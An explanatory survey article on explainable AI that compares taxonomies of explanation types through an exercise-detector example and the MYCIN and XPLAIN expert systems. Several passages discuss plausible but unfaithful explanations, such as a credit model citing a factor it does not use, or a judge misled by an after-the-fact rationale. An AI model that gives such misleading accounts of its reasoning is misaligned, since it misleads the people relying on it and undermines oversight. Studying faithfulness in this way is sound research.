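# What an AI agent can explain to people: types of explanation and the surveys that classify them

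## What it means for an agent to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests ways for AI systems to explain themselves to people. Much of this research concerns systems with a single output, such as a credit score or a label for a photograph. People have more to ask about an agent, because it takes in information, decides and acts towards a goal. They may want to know what information it holds, how it interpreted what it sensed, why it took one action over another and what it will do next. They ask mostly for practical reasons, such as a developer wanting to find the fault behind a strange result, or a customer whose loan application failed wanting to know what to change before trying again.

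Research on explaining AI systems predates the term XAI (explainable AI). In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written if-then rules. Such programs, including the medical system MYCIN, could explain a conclusion by showing the rules that led to it. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that these traces did not give users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not an explanation. By 2001 researchers in human-computer interaction were asking similar questions about context-aware devices, which sense where people are and what they are doing and respond to it. Machine learning then produced models that performed well but that nobody could interpret. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on the problem,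 and Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the term XAI to it. The latest work concerns agents built on language models, which plan, call tools such as search engines and work through many steps. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that an explanation of such an agent has to cover a whole trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and observations in a run, because success or failure depends on the sequence rather than on any single output.

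### Agent, explanation, target and recipient

Some researchers use the word "agent" more broadly than others. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, apply it to digital assistants, tutoring systems, service robots and self-driving cars. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, use it mainly for language models that plan and use tools, which they describe as the dominant kind today. The broader sense is more useful for comparing explanations. A device with two rules and a language model that books flights both take in information, decide and act towards a goal, and a person can ask either many of the same questions, although the answers are much harder to get from the language model.

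*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It distinguishes this answer from the process of working out an event's causes and selecting a few of them, and from the process of conveying those causes to somebody. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, similarly divides explanation by agents into generation, communication and reception. A robot might identify the right reason for a detour and still fail to explain it, because it expresses the reason badly or the listener misunderstands it.

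Miller deliberately leaves out explanations that cite no cause, such as an account of what happened. This is too narrow for agents, because someone who asks a robot what it has seen or how sure it is wants an explanation in the ordinary sense of the word. Rosenfeld and Richardson focus on the result instead, and call a system explainable if its user can understand its logic. Defining an explanation as information about an agent that answers a person's question about it serves both purposes.

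The target of an explanation is the thing it explains, and it can change from one question to the next. Miller gives an invented conversation between a person and a program that sorts pictures of arthropods and has labelled one of them a spider. The person asks why the label is spider and not beetle, and the program explains its decision by saying that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. The person asks why it inferred eight legs, and the program explains its reading of the picture by highlighting the legs it counted. The person then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program explains this piece of knowledge by saying that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled spiders. Finally, the person objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and the program explains its purpose, which is only to classify arthropods.

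The recipient is the person who gets the explanation. DARPA had in mind an end user who depends on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate a flagged event further. Engineers and regulators can also be recipients, and what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units whose settings come from training) that scores how similar two pictures are. Hardly anyone could follow how it calculates the score. A user may need only to see the two pictures and judge the likeness herself, but that would not help an engineer who wants to know why the network gets some pairs wrong.

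### The demand of Bellotti and Edwards

In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) cover nearly all of these targets in one phrase. They require systems that act on their inferences to show users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it", a property they call intelligibility. The first part covers the facts and rules an agent holds, and can naturally be extended to how reliable they are. The second covers how sensors, documents or training led to those facts. The third covers the agent's decisions, plans and goals. A system "knows" something here if it holds the information and can act on it, which need not imply a mind. The phrase doesn't mention why a system acts, but elsewhere in the essay Bellotti and Edwards ask that users understand the reasons for what it is doing or about to do.

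Bellotti and Edwards were writing about offices, meeting rooms, homes and conferences full of sensors. A system there might forward phone calls to whichever room a person has walked into, or infer that people sitting together want to share their notes. Their essay replied to Dey, Salber and Abowd, who had proposed building these systems from reusable components that separate sensing and inference from the application that acts on the results. Bellotti and Edwards objected that an application designed this way has no record of how its information was produced, so it cannot explain this to anyone.

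Their plainest example is a thermostat. It displays its setting, so a person in a sweltering room who sees a reasonable number can work out that the air conditioner has broken. If the thermostat were hidden, the machinery would work the same way, but the person could no longer tell a breakdown from a bad setting. In another example, one of the two authors discovered that a research system called PEPYS had been tracking and recording her movements before she volunteered to use it.

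Bellotti and Edwards asked for accountability as well as intelligibility. By accountability they meant that a system that mediates between people must let them see who is doing what, such as who has been reading whose notes. This concerns how users treat each other more than what the agent does. They also doubted that machines should act on guesses about human intentions at all, and predicted that systems relying on heavy machine interpretation of simple data would fail. That prediction has not held up well, and agents now do much of the interpreting and acting that Bellotti and Edwards wanted to leave to people. Intelligibility matters more as a result, because a person who supervises an agent needs the same information as a person who operates a thermostat but has fewer ways of getting it unaided.

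### An exercise detector

A small example makes it possible to check explanations against the thing they explain. The following device is a simplified version of one that Lim, Dey and Avrahami used in a 2009 study of explanations. A person wears it, and it reports whether the person is exercising. It has three sensors, which give whole numbers on arbitrary scales: body temperature from 1 to 10, heart rate from 1 to 5 and pace from 1 to 5. It follows two rules:

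- If pace is above 3, it reports "exercising" when heart rate is above 1, and "not exercising" otherwise.
- If pace is 3 or below, it reports "exercising" when temperature is above 5, and "not exercising" otherwise.

On one occasion the readings are temperature 8, heart rate 2 and pace 2, and the device reports "exercising". The wearer sees the report and does not know the rules. She might ask any of these questions:

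- What does the device measure, and what are my readings now?
- How did it arrive at a temperature of 8?
- How sure is it that I am exercising?
- Why did it report "exercising"?
- Why did it not report "not exercising"?
- What would it have reported if my heart rate had been 1?
- What would have to be different for it to report "not exercising"?
- How does it decide in general?
- What is it trying to achieve, and what will it do with the report?

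### Three distinctions

Explanations differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns how the system behaves in general. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, a letter listing the entries on her form that led to the refusal is a local explanation. A description of how entries affect the model's decisions across all applicants is a global one. Even if the letter is accurate, she may not be able to predict the model's decision on another applicant's form.

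Explanations also differ in where their information comes from. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) calls an explanation introspective if it comes from the same process that produced the decision and keeps the meaning of the steps. For example, a decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a list of the tests a case went through is an introspective explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from another system, or from observing the original system from outside. A second program might change a loan application one entry at a time, record how the scoring model responds, and report which entries made a difference. This post-hoc report may well be right, but it is based only on the cases the program tried.

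Sheh and Monteath treat the two as ends of a scale, and they don't think access to the inner process is enough by itself. A computer could print the contents of its memory after every instruction, which would be introspective in a sense but useless to people. Decision trees can have the same problem. If the boundary between two classes is a simple diagonal line, a tree that tests one quantity at a time has to approximate it with a staircase of small rules, and a person learns about as much from those rules as from the raw numbers inside a neural network.

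The remaining distinction is between how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did and how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call these faithfulness and plausibility. If a credit model refused an applicant because of her income, an explanation that cites her income is faithful. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation, which cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. The applicant would probably believe it, since lenders care about such things, and might then spend a year in a job she dislikes without improving her chances.

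Systems that produce explanations of this second sort are easy to build. Jacovi and Goldberg describe models with a separate text generator trained to imitate examples of written explanations. This training doesn't guarantee that the text matches how the model reached its decision. Language models raise the same worry because they write fluently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxy measures, whose results can vary with the task and the model. They can measure convincingness much more easily, by asking people.

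A justification is an argument that a decision is good. It does not describe how the system reached the decision, so it can be sound without being at all faithful to that process.

### Why many explanations fit one decision

Someone who sees only the detector's three readings and the word "exercising" could wrongly conclude that it reports "exercising" whenever the heart rate is above 1, or that it always reports "exercising", since both explanations fit what they saw. The sensors allow 250 combinations of readings, and the heart-rate explanation predicts the right report for 175 of them. It is right for all 100 combinations with a pace above 3, so a wearer who checked it only while running would never find a mistake.

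More observations rule out more of these rivals, but they cannot settle how the device works. Even a wearer who tried all 250 combinations would know only what the detector reports. A device that looked up each answer in a stored table would report the same results without comparing any reading with a threshold. Sheh and Monteath compare the problem to drawing curves through a single data point, since infinitely many curves pass through it. Many explanations, possibly infinitely many, fit any finite set of decisions, and in their view only one truly matches the underlying process.

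That last claim is straightforward for the detector, because anyone who has the two rules can say which explanation matches them. It is less clear for neural networks, even with complete access to the inside. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to output 1 only when its two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ. They tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects input to output, to see whether it could do the task alone, and 85 did so perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the units' actual values, and found 535.8 on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network that might be running them, and found 159 perfect matches, with some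 for both algorithms. Most of the resulting explanations were incompatible with one another, and the researchers saw no agreed criterion for choosing among them.

In a wider set of networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Some of this excess may arise because the networks and tasks were so simple. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But later work suggests that the problem persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), though the differing circuits there computed the same function, a milder disagreement. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in three families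 of language models and finds that alternative explanations are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident. Looking inside a network therefore rules out many explanations that fit its outputs, but may still leave more than one.

Whether an explanation needs to reflect the agent's actual reasoning depends on what the recipient will do with it. Sheh and Monteath think a household robot that has surprised its owner can reasonably give whichever explanation she will most readily understand, provided it fits the behaviour she is likely to see. They do not extend this to accident investigations or legal compliance, where people need the real reason. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation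 may be the worst kind to give in this case. The judge would also struggle to detect it, since an explanation constructed afterwards can look identical to one drawn from the decision process.

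## How surveys classify explanations

Researchers have not agreed on a list of the kinds of explanation an AI agent can give. They have sorted explanations by the question they answer, their content, the source of their information, the kind of reasoning the agent does, and the technique that produces them. These classifications overlap a good deal, and they are hard to compare in the abstract because they use the same words for different things.

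With a temperature of 8, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2, the exercise detector reports "exercising". One correct explanation is "exercising, because pace is at most 3 and temperature is above 5". This explanation is short and comes directly from the device's rules, so any scheme for classifying explanations ought to have a place for it.

### By question

Lim and Dey (2009) started from what users want to know. They used scenarios from four real context-aware applications, the kind of sensing system that Bellotti and Edwards had written about. In a first experiment, they collected the kinds of information people wanted and when they wanted it. In a second, they asked users which kinds they would choose and whether getting them would be satisfying. Of the ten types on their list, six match questions that the wearer of the detector might ask anyway: input (what it measures), why, why not,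 how (how it decides in general), what if and certainty. The other four are output (what reports the device can give), what else (what else it is doing), control (how the wearer can change or correct it) and situation (what is going on around her).

The test sentence answers the "why" question. It also partly answers two others, since the wearer learns that the device measures pace and temperature ("input") and sees one branch of its rules ("how"). It does not answer "what if". With a temperature of 8 and a heart rate of 2, the device reports "exercising" at any pace, but a wearer could easily take the sentence to mean that a pace above 3 would have changed the report.

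A designer can use the list as a checklist, but it classifies questions and doesn't assess how accurately a system answers them. A device that output a guess about why it acted would satisfy the "why" entry as well as one that reported the actual reason. The list also has no entry for the system's goal. This omission probably mattered little for the sensing devices of 2009, whose purpose was usually obvious, but it matters for an agent that sets its own subgoals.

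### By content

An older approach sorts explanations by the knowledge they convey. *Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) distinguishes trace, justification, strategic and terminological explanations. A trace gives the facts and rules that led to a conclusion, as the test sentence does. A justification gives the deeper knowledge that supports a rule. The detector's justification might be that exertion warms the body, so a warm person who is barely moving from the spot may well be lifting weights. A strategic explanation describes how the system approaches the problem, for instance that it checks pace first because pace determines which other sensor it needs. A terminological explanation defines a term the system uses, such as "pace".

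These four fit expert systems well, because the people who wrote the rules could also write down the reasons for them and define their terms. A trained neural network has no such written reasons. The scheme also has no category for explaining how sure the system is or what would have changed its answer.

*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017) is a much larger effort of the same kind, with categories drawn from the literature it reviews. It covers systems that give advice, from medical expert systems to the recommenders in online shops. Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. In the 190 that described a technique or a working tool, they labelled what each explanation contained, then merged labels that meant the same thing. For example, they merged "trade-off" into "pros and cons". This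 gave 17 types of content in four groups. The number after each type is how many of the approaches used it, and one approach could use several.

| Group | Types of content |
|---|---|
| User preferences and inputs | Decisive input values (29), preference match (7), feature importance analysis (2), suitability estimate (2) |
| Decision process | Inference trace (104), inference and domain knowledge (30), side-outcomes of the method, such as a confidence figure (7), statistics on the system's own record (4) |
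| Background information | Knowledge about peers (11), similar alternatives (7), relationships between pieces of knowledge (6), background data (3), knowledge about the community (2) |
| Alternatives and their features | Decisive features (25), pros and cons (17), domination of one alternative by another (1), irrelevant features (1) |

Over half of the approaches gave an inference trace. This shows what researchers built, largely in the era of expert systems, but it is not evidence that traces are what people need. Nunes and Jannach note that non-experts often found such explanations hard to understand.

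The test sentence is an "inference trace", because it reports the tests that led to the result. It also qualifies as "decisive input values", because it includes only the inputs that determined the result and leaves out heart rate. The labels can be combined, so the sentence can have both. "Decisive features" does not apply, because it concerns the features of the options on offer, such as the weight of a recommended camera, and "exercising" has no features in that sense.

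Some of the gaps in Nunes and Jannach's survey come from how they chose papers. They included only explanations given to end users about a specific decision, in systems that choose among a limited number of alternatives. They left out background knowledge that does not depend on the case, such as a definition of "pace". They included descriptions of a system's general logic only when these accompanied a particular piece of advice. They also excluded systems that compute a single best solution to a mathematical problem, which rules out much of automated planning.

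Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, objected that existing taxonomies described what models could produce and neglected what users needed. One well-known taxonomy, they complained, mixed up types of explanation with the form in which a system presents them, such as text or pictures. They drew nine types from the literature and refined their account of them with clinicians who treat diabetes. Three specialists first described the support they wanted, and clinicians then worked through a complex patient case with a prototype. Each type comes with a sample question:

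- Case-based: in what other situations has the system made this recommendation?
- Contextual: what broader information about the situation prompted it?
- Contrastive: why option A and not option B, the usual choice?
- Counterfactual: what if this input had been different?
- Everyday: why does this option make sense, in terms of general knowledge?
- Scientific: which studies support it?
- Simulation-based: what would happen if someone followed the recommendation?
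- Statistical: what percentage of people with this condition have recovered?
- Trace-based: what steps led to the recommendation?

A system must also meet certain conditions before it can offer each type of explanation. A trace-based explanation needs a record of the steps behind a recommendation. The detector could easily keep one, so the test sentence fits this type. A contrastive explanation needs a second possible result and the facts that would have led to it. Adding "whereas a temperature of 5 or below would have given 'not exercising'" to the test sentence would supply both. Chari and colleagues wrote these conditions in a machine-readable form, called an ontology, so that designers could look up which explanations their system can support.

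Much of this list concerns evidence outside the system. Scientific explanations are close to what Gregor and Benbasat call justification. Simulation-based explanations give the predicted consequences of taking the advice, which few other schemes include. This focus reflects the medical setting, since it matters more to a doctor whether a drug will work than which branch of a program recommended it. None of the nine types covers the agent's goals or how it makes decisions in general. The statistical type covers how often an outcome occurs in people, which can differ from how sure the system is of its answer.

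### By source

Unlike these lists, a scheme Sheh proposed in 2017 tries to separate true accounts of a system's reasoning from plausible guesses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020), a review of about 350 articles, describes the scheme's five types. Teaching explanations tell people about the concepts a system has learned, such as the walls that limit where a robot can go. Introspective tracing explanations use the system's reasoning to find the cause of a fault and a way to fix it. Introspective informative explanations use the same reasoning to help people work with the system. Post-hoc explanations account for a decision without necessarily following the reasoning that produced it, and execution explanations do the same for how the system carried out the decision. A robot gives these last two types when it describes its route and each movement along it without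 mentioning the routes it rejected.

The test sentence is an introspective informative explanation when the wearer receives it, but introspective tracing when an engineer receives it while looking for a bug. The five types therefore depend on both where the information comes from and what someone wants it for.

Sheh and Monteath replaced the five types with three separate dimensions in 2018, but did not post the work to an open archive until 2026. The first dimension is source, which ranges from introspective to post-hoc, as described above.

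The second, depth, is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the system used its current inputs. A model explanation also covers how the system's training data or background knowledge led it to work that way. A robot that has taken the long way round a building and says "Because Fred told me to go that way last week" is giving a model explanation. Sheh and Monteath also divide attribute explanations into two kinds. Some only identify the inputs that mattered, for example by highlighting the important regions of a picture, and others describe how the system used them.

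The third dimension is scope. An explanation of a specific decision, or group of decisions, is a justification. Anything more general is teaching, which includes giving examples of similar cases or describing the difference between two classes. (Their discussion of accident investigations interchanges the names of depth and scope, so the definitions in their third section are the ones to use.)

Under this scheme, the test sentence is introspective, concerns attributes and is a justification. It gives the thresholds, so it shows how the device used the attributes, whereas "Because of your pace and temperature" would only identify them. By the same dimensions, it lacks a model explanation of why the temperature threshold is 5, and it does not teach the wearer what happens at a pace of 4.

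But the sentence counts as introspective only if the device derived it from its own rules. A second program could have produced the same sentence just by trying out readings and observing the reports. A system would therefore have to disclose where its explanation came from, and the recipient would have to believe that disclosure.

Sheh and Monteath think researchers have largely forgotten both model explanations and teaching explanations. They explicitly set aside how to present an explanation and how to fit it to an audience. The three dimensions don't include certainty or goals.

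### By level of agent

*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) presents a scheme in which goals are central. Dazeley and colleagues borrowed it from researchers who study how much intention lies behind animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that raises the alarm at a snake may be reacting automatically, while one that heads for a patch of colour in the trees may want fruit, and describing what it saw would not explain much without mentioning that goal. They considered the standard model in psychology, which starts from social influences and works down to biology, but chose to build up from simple reactions because AI systems mostly decide from data.

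They illustrate the levels with a self-driving car that fails to avoid a person pushing a bicycle. A reactive explanation refers to the immediate input, in this case that the car did not recognise the person. A disposition explanation refers to the car's goals, beliefs or memories, such as wanting to stay in the right-hand lane for an approaching exit. A social explanation refers to what the car believed about somebody else's mind, such as that the person was giving way. A cultural explanation refers to what the car believed others expected of it, such as that a car with the right of way would carry on. A fifth type, the reflective explanation, runs alongside these four and covers how the system produced or chose its explanation.

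The test sentence is a reactive explanation. It is arguably also reflective, because Dazeley and colleagues count the path through a decision tree as both when the path directly shows how the system processed its input. The detector has no explanations at the higher levels. They consider it fairly meaningless to ask a decision tree, or most other systems that only make predictions, about its motives, because it has none beyond the task its programmers gave it. Miller's arthropod program shows that stating even that task can occasionally be useful.

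The same question can be answered at several levels. Someone who asks why the car did not give way could receive an answer from any of the first four. Dazeley and colleagues suggest that the agent find the right level in conversation, since giving all four answers at once would overload the listener. They mostly leave out global explanations, which they think matter little to everyday users. The upper levels described future research more than existing systems. For example, Dazeley and colleagues knew of no attempt to explain the behaviour of an agent that sets out to change people's beliefs.

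### By method

To build the taxonomy in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 70 surveys published up to early 2021, collected their terms and merged the many synonyms. For example, a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs may be called model-agnostic, pedagogical or black-box, depending on the survey, and faithfulness is also called fidelity, soundness and causality.

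They arranged the result in the order someone would build an explanation system. The problem comes first: what task the model performs, on what kind of data, and how far people can understand the model as it is. The properties of the explaining component come next, including whether it needs access to the model's insides, whether its explanations are local or global, what it explains, what form its output takes and whether users can interact with it. Measures of quality come last, grouped by how much they involve people. Some need nobody, some need people to do a simplified task, and some need the whole system in real use.

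Two parts of the scheme are closest to what other schemes call types of explanation. One is the object of explanation, which can be the model's processing, its inner representation of the world, its development during training, its uncertainty or its data. The other is the type of output, such as similar examples, contrastive or counterfactual cases, typical cases (prototypes), scores for the importance of each input, rules, plots of how one input affects the result, and graphs.

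The test sentence is therefore labeled as a local explanation of a classification task on tabular data, performed by an inherently interpretable model. Its object is the model's processing, and its output is a rule in the form of text. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, an interpretable model that serves as its own explanation is naturally 100 percent faithful. If the second program had produced the sentence by trial and error, most of these labels would stay the same, but the explanation would be post-hoc and model-agnostic, and somebody would have to measure its faithfulness.

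This is the most detailed of the schemes, and the best one for an engineer choosing between techniques. It deliberately leaves out the analysis of who needs the explanation and for what, which Schwalbe and Finzel say should come first in any real design. Its objects of explanation also don't include an agent's goals or plans. They come from surveys that mostly cover models making single predictions, and Schwalbe and Finzel put the two surveys they discuss on reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from rewards) in a separate category.

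### Where the schemes agree and where they cross

Every scheme has a place for the test sentence, and some have two.

| Scheme | Place of the test sentence | Examples of what has no clear place |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Dey | Why | Goals, meaning of terms |
| Gregor and Benbasat | Trace | Certainty, what if |
| Nunes and Jannach | Inference trace, decisive input values | Meaning of terms, the agent's own goals |
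| Chari and colleagues | Trace-based | General workings, goals |
| Sheh's five types | Introspective informative, or introspective tracing for an engineer | Certainty, goals |
| Sheh and Monteath | Introspective, attribute use, justification | Certainty, goals |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Reactive, also reflective | Certainty, meaning of terms |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Local, processing, rule-based | Goals, meaning of terms |

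The three schemes based on content agree closely, since each classifies the sentence as some sort of trace. The other schemes classify it by different properties, so the same sentence can answer a why-question, be introspective and be reactive. Most of the apparent disagreement between schemes arises because they classify different properties.

The vocabulary causes more trouble because words such as "why" and "how" have different meanings in different papers. Lim and Dey use "why" for questions about a particular result and "how" for questions about the system in general, and Schwalbe and Finzel do much the same. In the expert-system tradition that Nunes and Jannach describe, "how" questions are about how the system reached a particular conclusion, and "why" questions are about why it is requesting information from the user. So the 37 studies that Nunes and Jannach count as addressing "why"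 questions are not evidence about the question the test sentence answers.

"Justification" is used even less consistently. It can mean the deeper knowledge behind a rule (Gregor and Benbasat), any explanation of a specific decision (Sheh and Monteath), or an argument that a decision is good. The test sentence is a justification only in the second sense. The meaning of "execution" seems to have shifted too. Vilone and Longo say execution explanations need not follow the system's reasoning, but Sheh and Monteath use the word for a complete dump of a program's memory, which they class as technically introspective. Either the meaning changed between the two versions or the summary described it imprecisely.

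Differences in how surveys define "counterfactual" matter most in practice, because people act on such explanations. For Chari and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation starts from a changed input and gives the new result, while for Schwalbe and Finzel it starts from the desired result and gives the change that would produce it. A rejected loan applicant usually needs the second kind, since with only the first she would have to try one set of figures after another. Lim and Dey have a separate entry only for the first. Sheh and Monteath use the question of how far an attribute would have to change as an example of teaching, because it concerns the boundary between decisions. Dazeley and colleagues classify the question of whether a changed factor would have changed the decision as reactive explanation. A count of "counterfactual methods" across these works would therefore combine different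 kinds of explanation.

A few of the wearer's questions, such as how the device arrived at a temperature of 8, do not fit well into any of the surveys' categories. Lim and Dey would give her the reading, and Schwalbe and Finzel would look at the model's inner representation, but neither would explain how the sensor produced the 8 that the detector's model takes as input. The categories also do not fit the explanations that Chaduvula and colleagues want for agents that work through many steps, which cover a whole run. Such an explanation covers more than one decision but does not describe how the agent behaves in general, so it is neither local nor global in the usual senses.

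### One taxonomy or several

The number of methods is one argument for a single taxonomy. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, found more than 100 algorithms in 30 surveys published since 2022. About 82 percent of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five of the surveys, and 91 percent in fewer than ten. A survey picked at random from the 30 would have at most a 13 percent chance of including any given algorithm from that 82 percent.

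These figures cover only post-hoc methods for models that people cannot read directly, so they exclude explanations like the detector's. A low count may also be reasonable for a method that is new or a minor variation on a better-known one. And surveys can list different methods while agreeing on the categories. Schwalbe and Finzel provide better evidence on whether surveys agree on categories. They looked closely at the most detailed earlier collections of categories and found that each contained some that the others lacked.

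Schwalbe and Finzel argue that a common scheme would let a beginner see that four terms mean the same thing, a practitioner compare methods fairly, and a researcher notice combinations that nobody has tried. Sheh and Monteath similarly argue that people who specify a system and people who build it need the same words, since otherwise a buyer can ask for an "explainable" system and get one that doesn't meet the need.

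Vilone and Longo, however, observe that different users, problems and behaviours call for different explanations, and that this has produced many ad hoc classifications that are hard to merge. Their own review shows the difficulty, because it treats reconstructive and ontological explanations, which come from different schemes, as two names for one type. The first scheme separates trace-based explanations, which show system designers everything the program did, from reconstructive ones, which build a story for end users. A reconstructive explanation of high water pressure under a dam might say that soil has eroded and broken the drainage pipes, slowing the drainage, however the program reached that conclusion. In the other scheme, an ontological explanation describes a system's components and how they are related. The story about the dam doesn't describe the program's components, so a designer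 who relied on the merger could easily build the wrong type of explanation.

Sovrano and colleagues made a scheme for one purpose, to find which methods could help a company meet the explanation duties in the European Union's AI Act. They sorted those duties by who receives the explanation, whether it concerns a single output or the whole system, and whether it comes before or after the decision. They then scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties the law might require. Decision trees that stand in for another model scored 1 for stability, because small changes in the data can produce a quite different tree. An explanation worded exactly like the detector's might therefore be weak evidence if it came from such a stand-in. The scores are rough. They began as ChatGPT's estimates, all of which the researchers changed after reviewing the literature, and they are meaningful only for comparing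 these ten methods with each other. Even so, a company could use them to decide which method to try first, which it could not do with any of the general schemes.

On balance, several classification schemes seem better than one, provided that they share a vocabulary. Schwalbe and Finzel's unified taxonomy is itself a set of parallel labels, seven of which they single out as the most significant, and it does not assign each explanation a single type. That looks like the right design, because properties such as source and scope vary independently. Arranging them in one tree would require deciding which matters most, and that depends on the reader. An accident investigator would put source first, while a patient would probably start with the question she wants answered.

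It is also unclear how useful these schemes are. Schwalbe and Finzel showed that theirs could be applied by sorting more than 50 methods into it themselves. Chari and colleagues wrote five questions to test theirs, such as what the components of a scientific explanation are, and checked that the questions could be answered using the ontology. Neither exercise shows that two people would classify the same explanation in the same way, or that designers who use a taxonomy give people better explanations than designers who do not.

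## Explaining what the agent knows and how sure it is

Most of these schemes lack a clear place for either how sure an agent is or what its terms mean, although people ask about both. An agent can give four kinds of information about its knowledge, and a system that can provide one of them often can't provide the others:

- What it holds to be true. The exercise detector holds two rules and three current readings.
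- What its terms mean. A "pace" of 2 could refer to steps, speed or something else.
- Where the knowledge came from. An engineer may have picked the temperature threshold of 5, or a program may have fitted it to recordings of people exercising.
- Where the knowledge ends. Someone sitting in a sauna might have a temperature of 8 and a pace of 1, and the device would report "exercising".

A program can easily print what it holds to be true if a person wrote its knowledge down as rules, but the other three are harder.

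### Rules without reasons

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. It could show a doctor that it had applied the rule, but it could not give the reason for the rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) supplies the missing steps. The drug binds to growing bone, which permanently discolours the teeth. Doctors should avoid it because this is an undesirable change to the body. MYCIN worked without these steps because they are the same for every child, so the people who wrote the rule did not need to include them.

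Clancey noticed the gap while working on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Students remember a rule better if they know the reason for it, and experts need the reason to judge when to break the rule. If a seven-year-old had a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline could treat, most doctors would accept stained teeth. MYCIN couldn't weigh the staining against the infection because it had no record that tetracycline stains teeth. The age limit is also hard to check without the reason. Clancey gives it as 8 in 1982 and as 7 in a later recollection, and the rule doesn't show which is right.

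Many rules need much less justification than this one. Some of MYCIN's rules identify an organism by its properties, some state everyday facts (male patients are not pregnant), and some follow from a definition. Clancey thinks that for these rules it is enough to say which kind they are. Rules that rest on a causal process need more, and it isn't obvious where their explanation should stop, since asking how tetracycline binds to bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. He suggests stopping at something the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are bad, which few people would question.

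MYCIN also did not encode the meanings of many of its terms. Several of its rules concluded that *E. coli* may be causing an infection, but the program contained no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) prefers to call it a design rationale, a record of why people chose the rule and what was wrong with the previous one. People can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a system could keep a reason for every rule and still have some bad rules.

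### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that kept the reasons for its rules by recording how it had arrived at each one. The test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. An older version of this program explained itself by translating its code into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it replied that its goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was accurate but did not explain why calcium matters. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

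In the new version, an automatic programmer wrote the advisor and kept a record of its work. The programmer used two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more likely to take its rhythm from the wrong place. The domain principles held methods, such as lowering the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that worsens its dangerous effects.

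The automatic programmer worked from the top down:

1. It started with the goal of administering digitalis and split this into smaller goals, including anticipating poisoning.
2. It found the principle about dangerous effects, which applies to that smaller goal.
3. It searched the domain model for conditions that fit the principle, and found high calcium and low potassium.
4. It filled in the principle once for each condition, producing one instruction to reduce the dose if calcium is high and another to reduce it if potassium is low.
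5. It split the remaining goals in the same way until only basic operations such as arithmetic were left, and it saved the whole tree of goals along with the facts it had matched.

When a doctor asked the finished advisor why it needed the potassium level, XPLAIN found the current step in this tree and translated the goal above it, the matched facts and the filled-in principle into English. The doctor learned that low potassium and digitalis disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, and that the advisor would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low.

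Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old advisor adjusted the dose for myxedema, a thyroid disease, because it treated the disease as one of the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis. The new principle required that the condition and the drug add to each other's effects, which myxedema and digitalis do not. Swartout found in the medical literature that the disease instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates.

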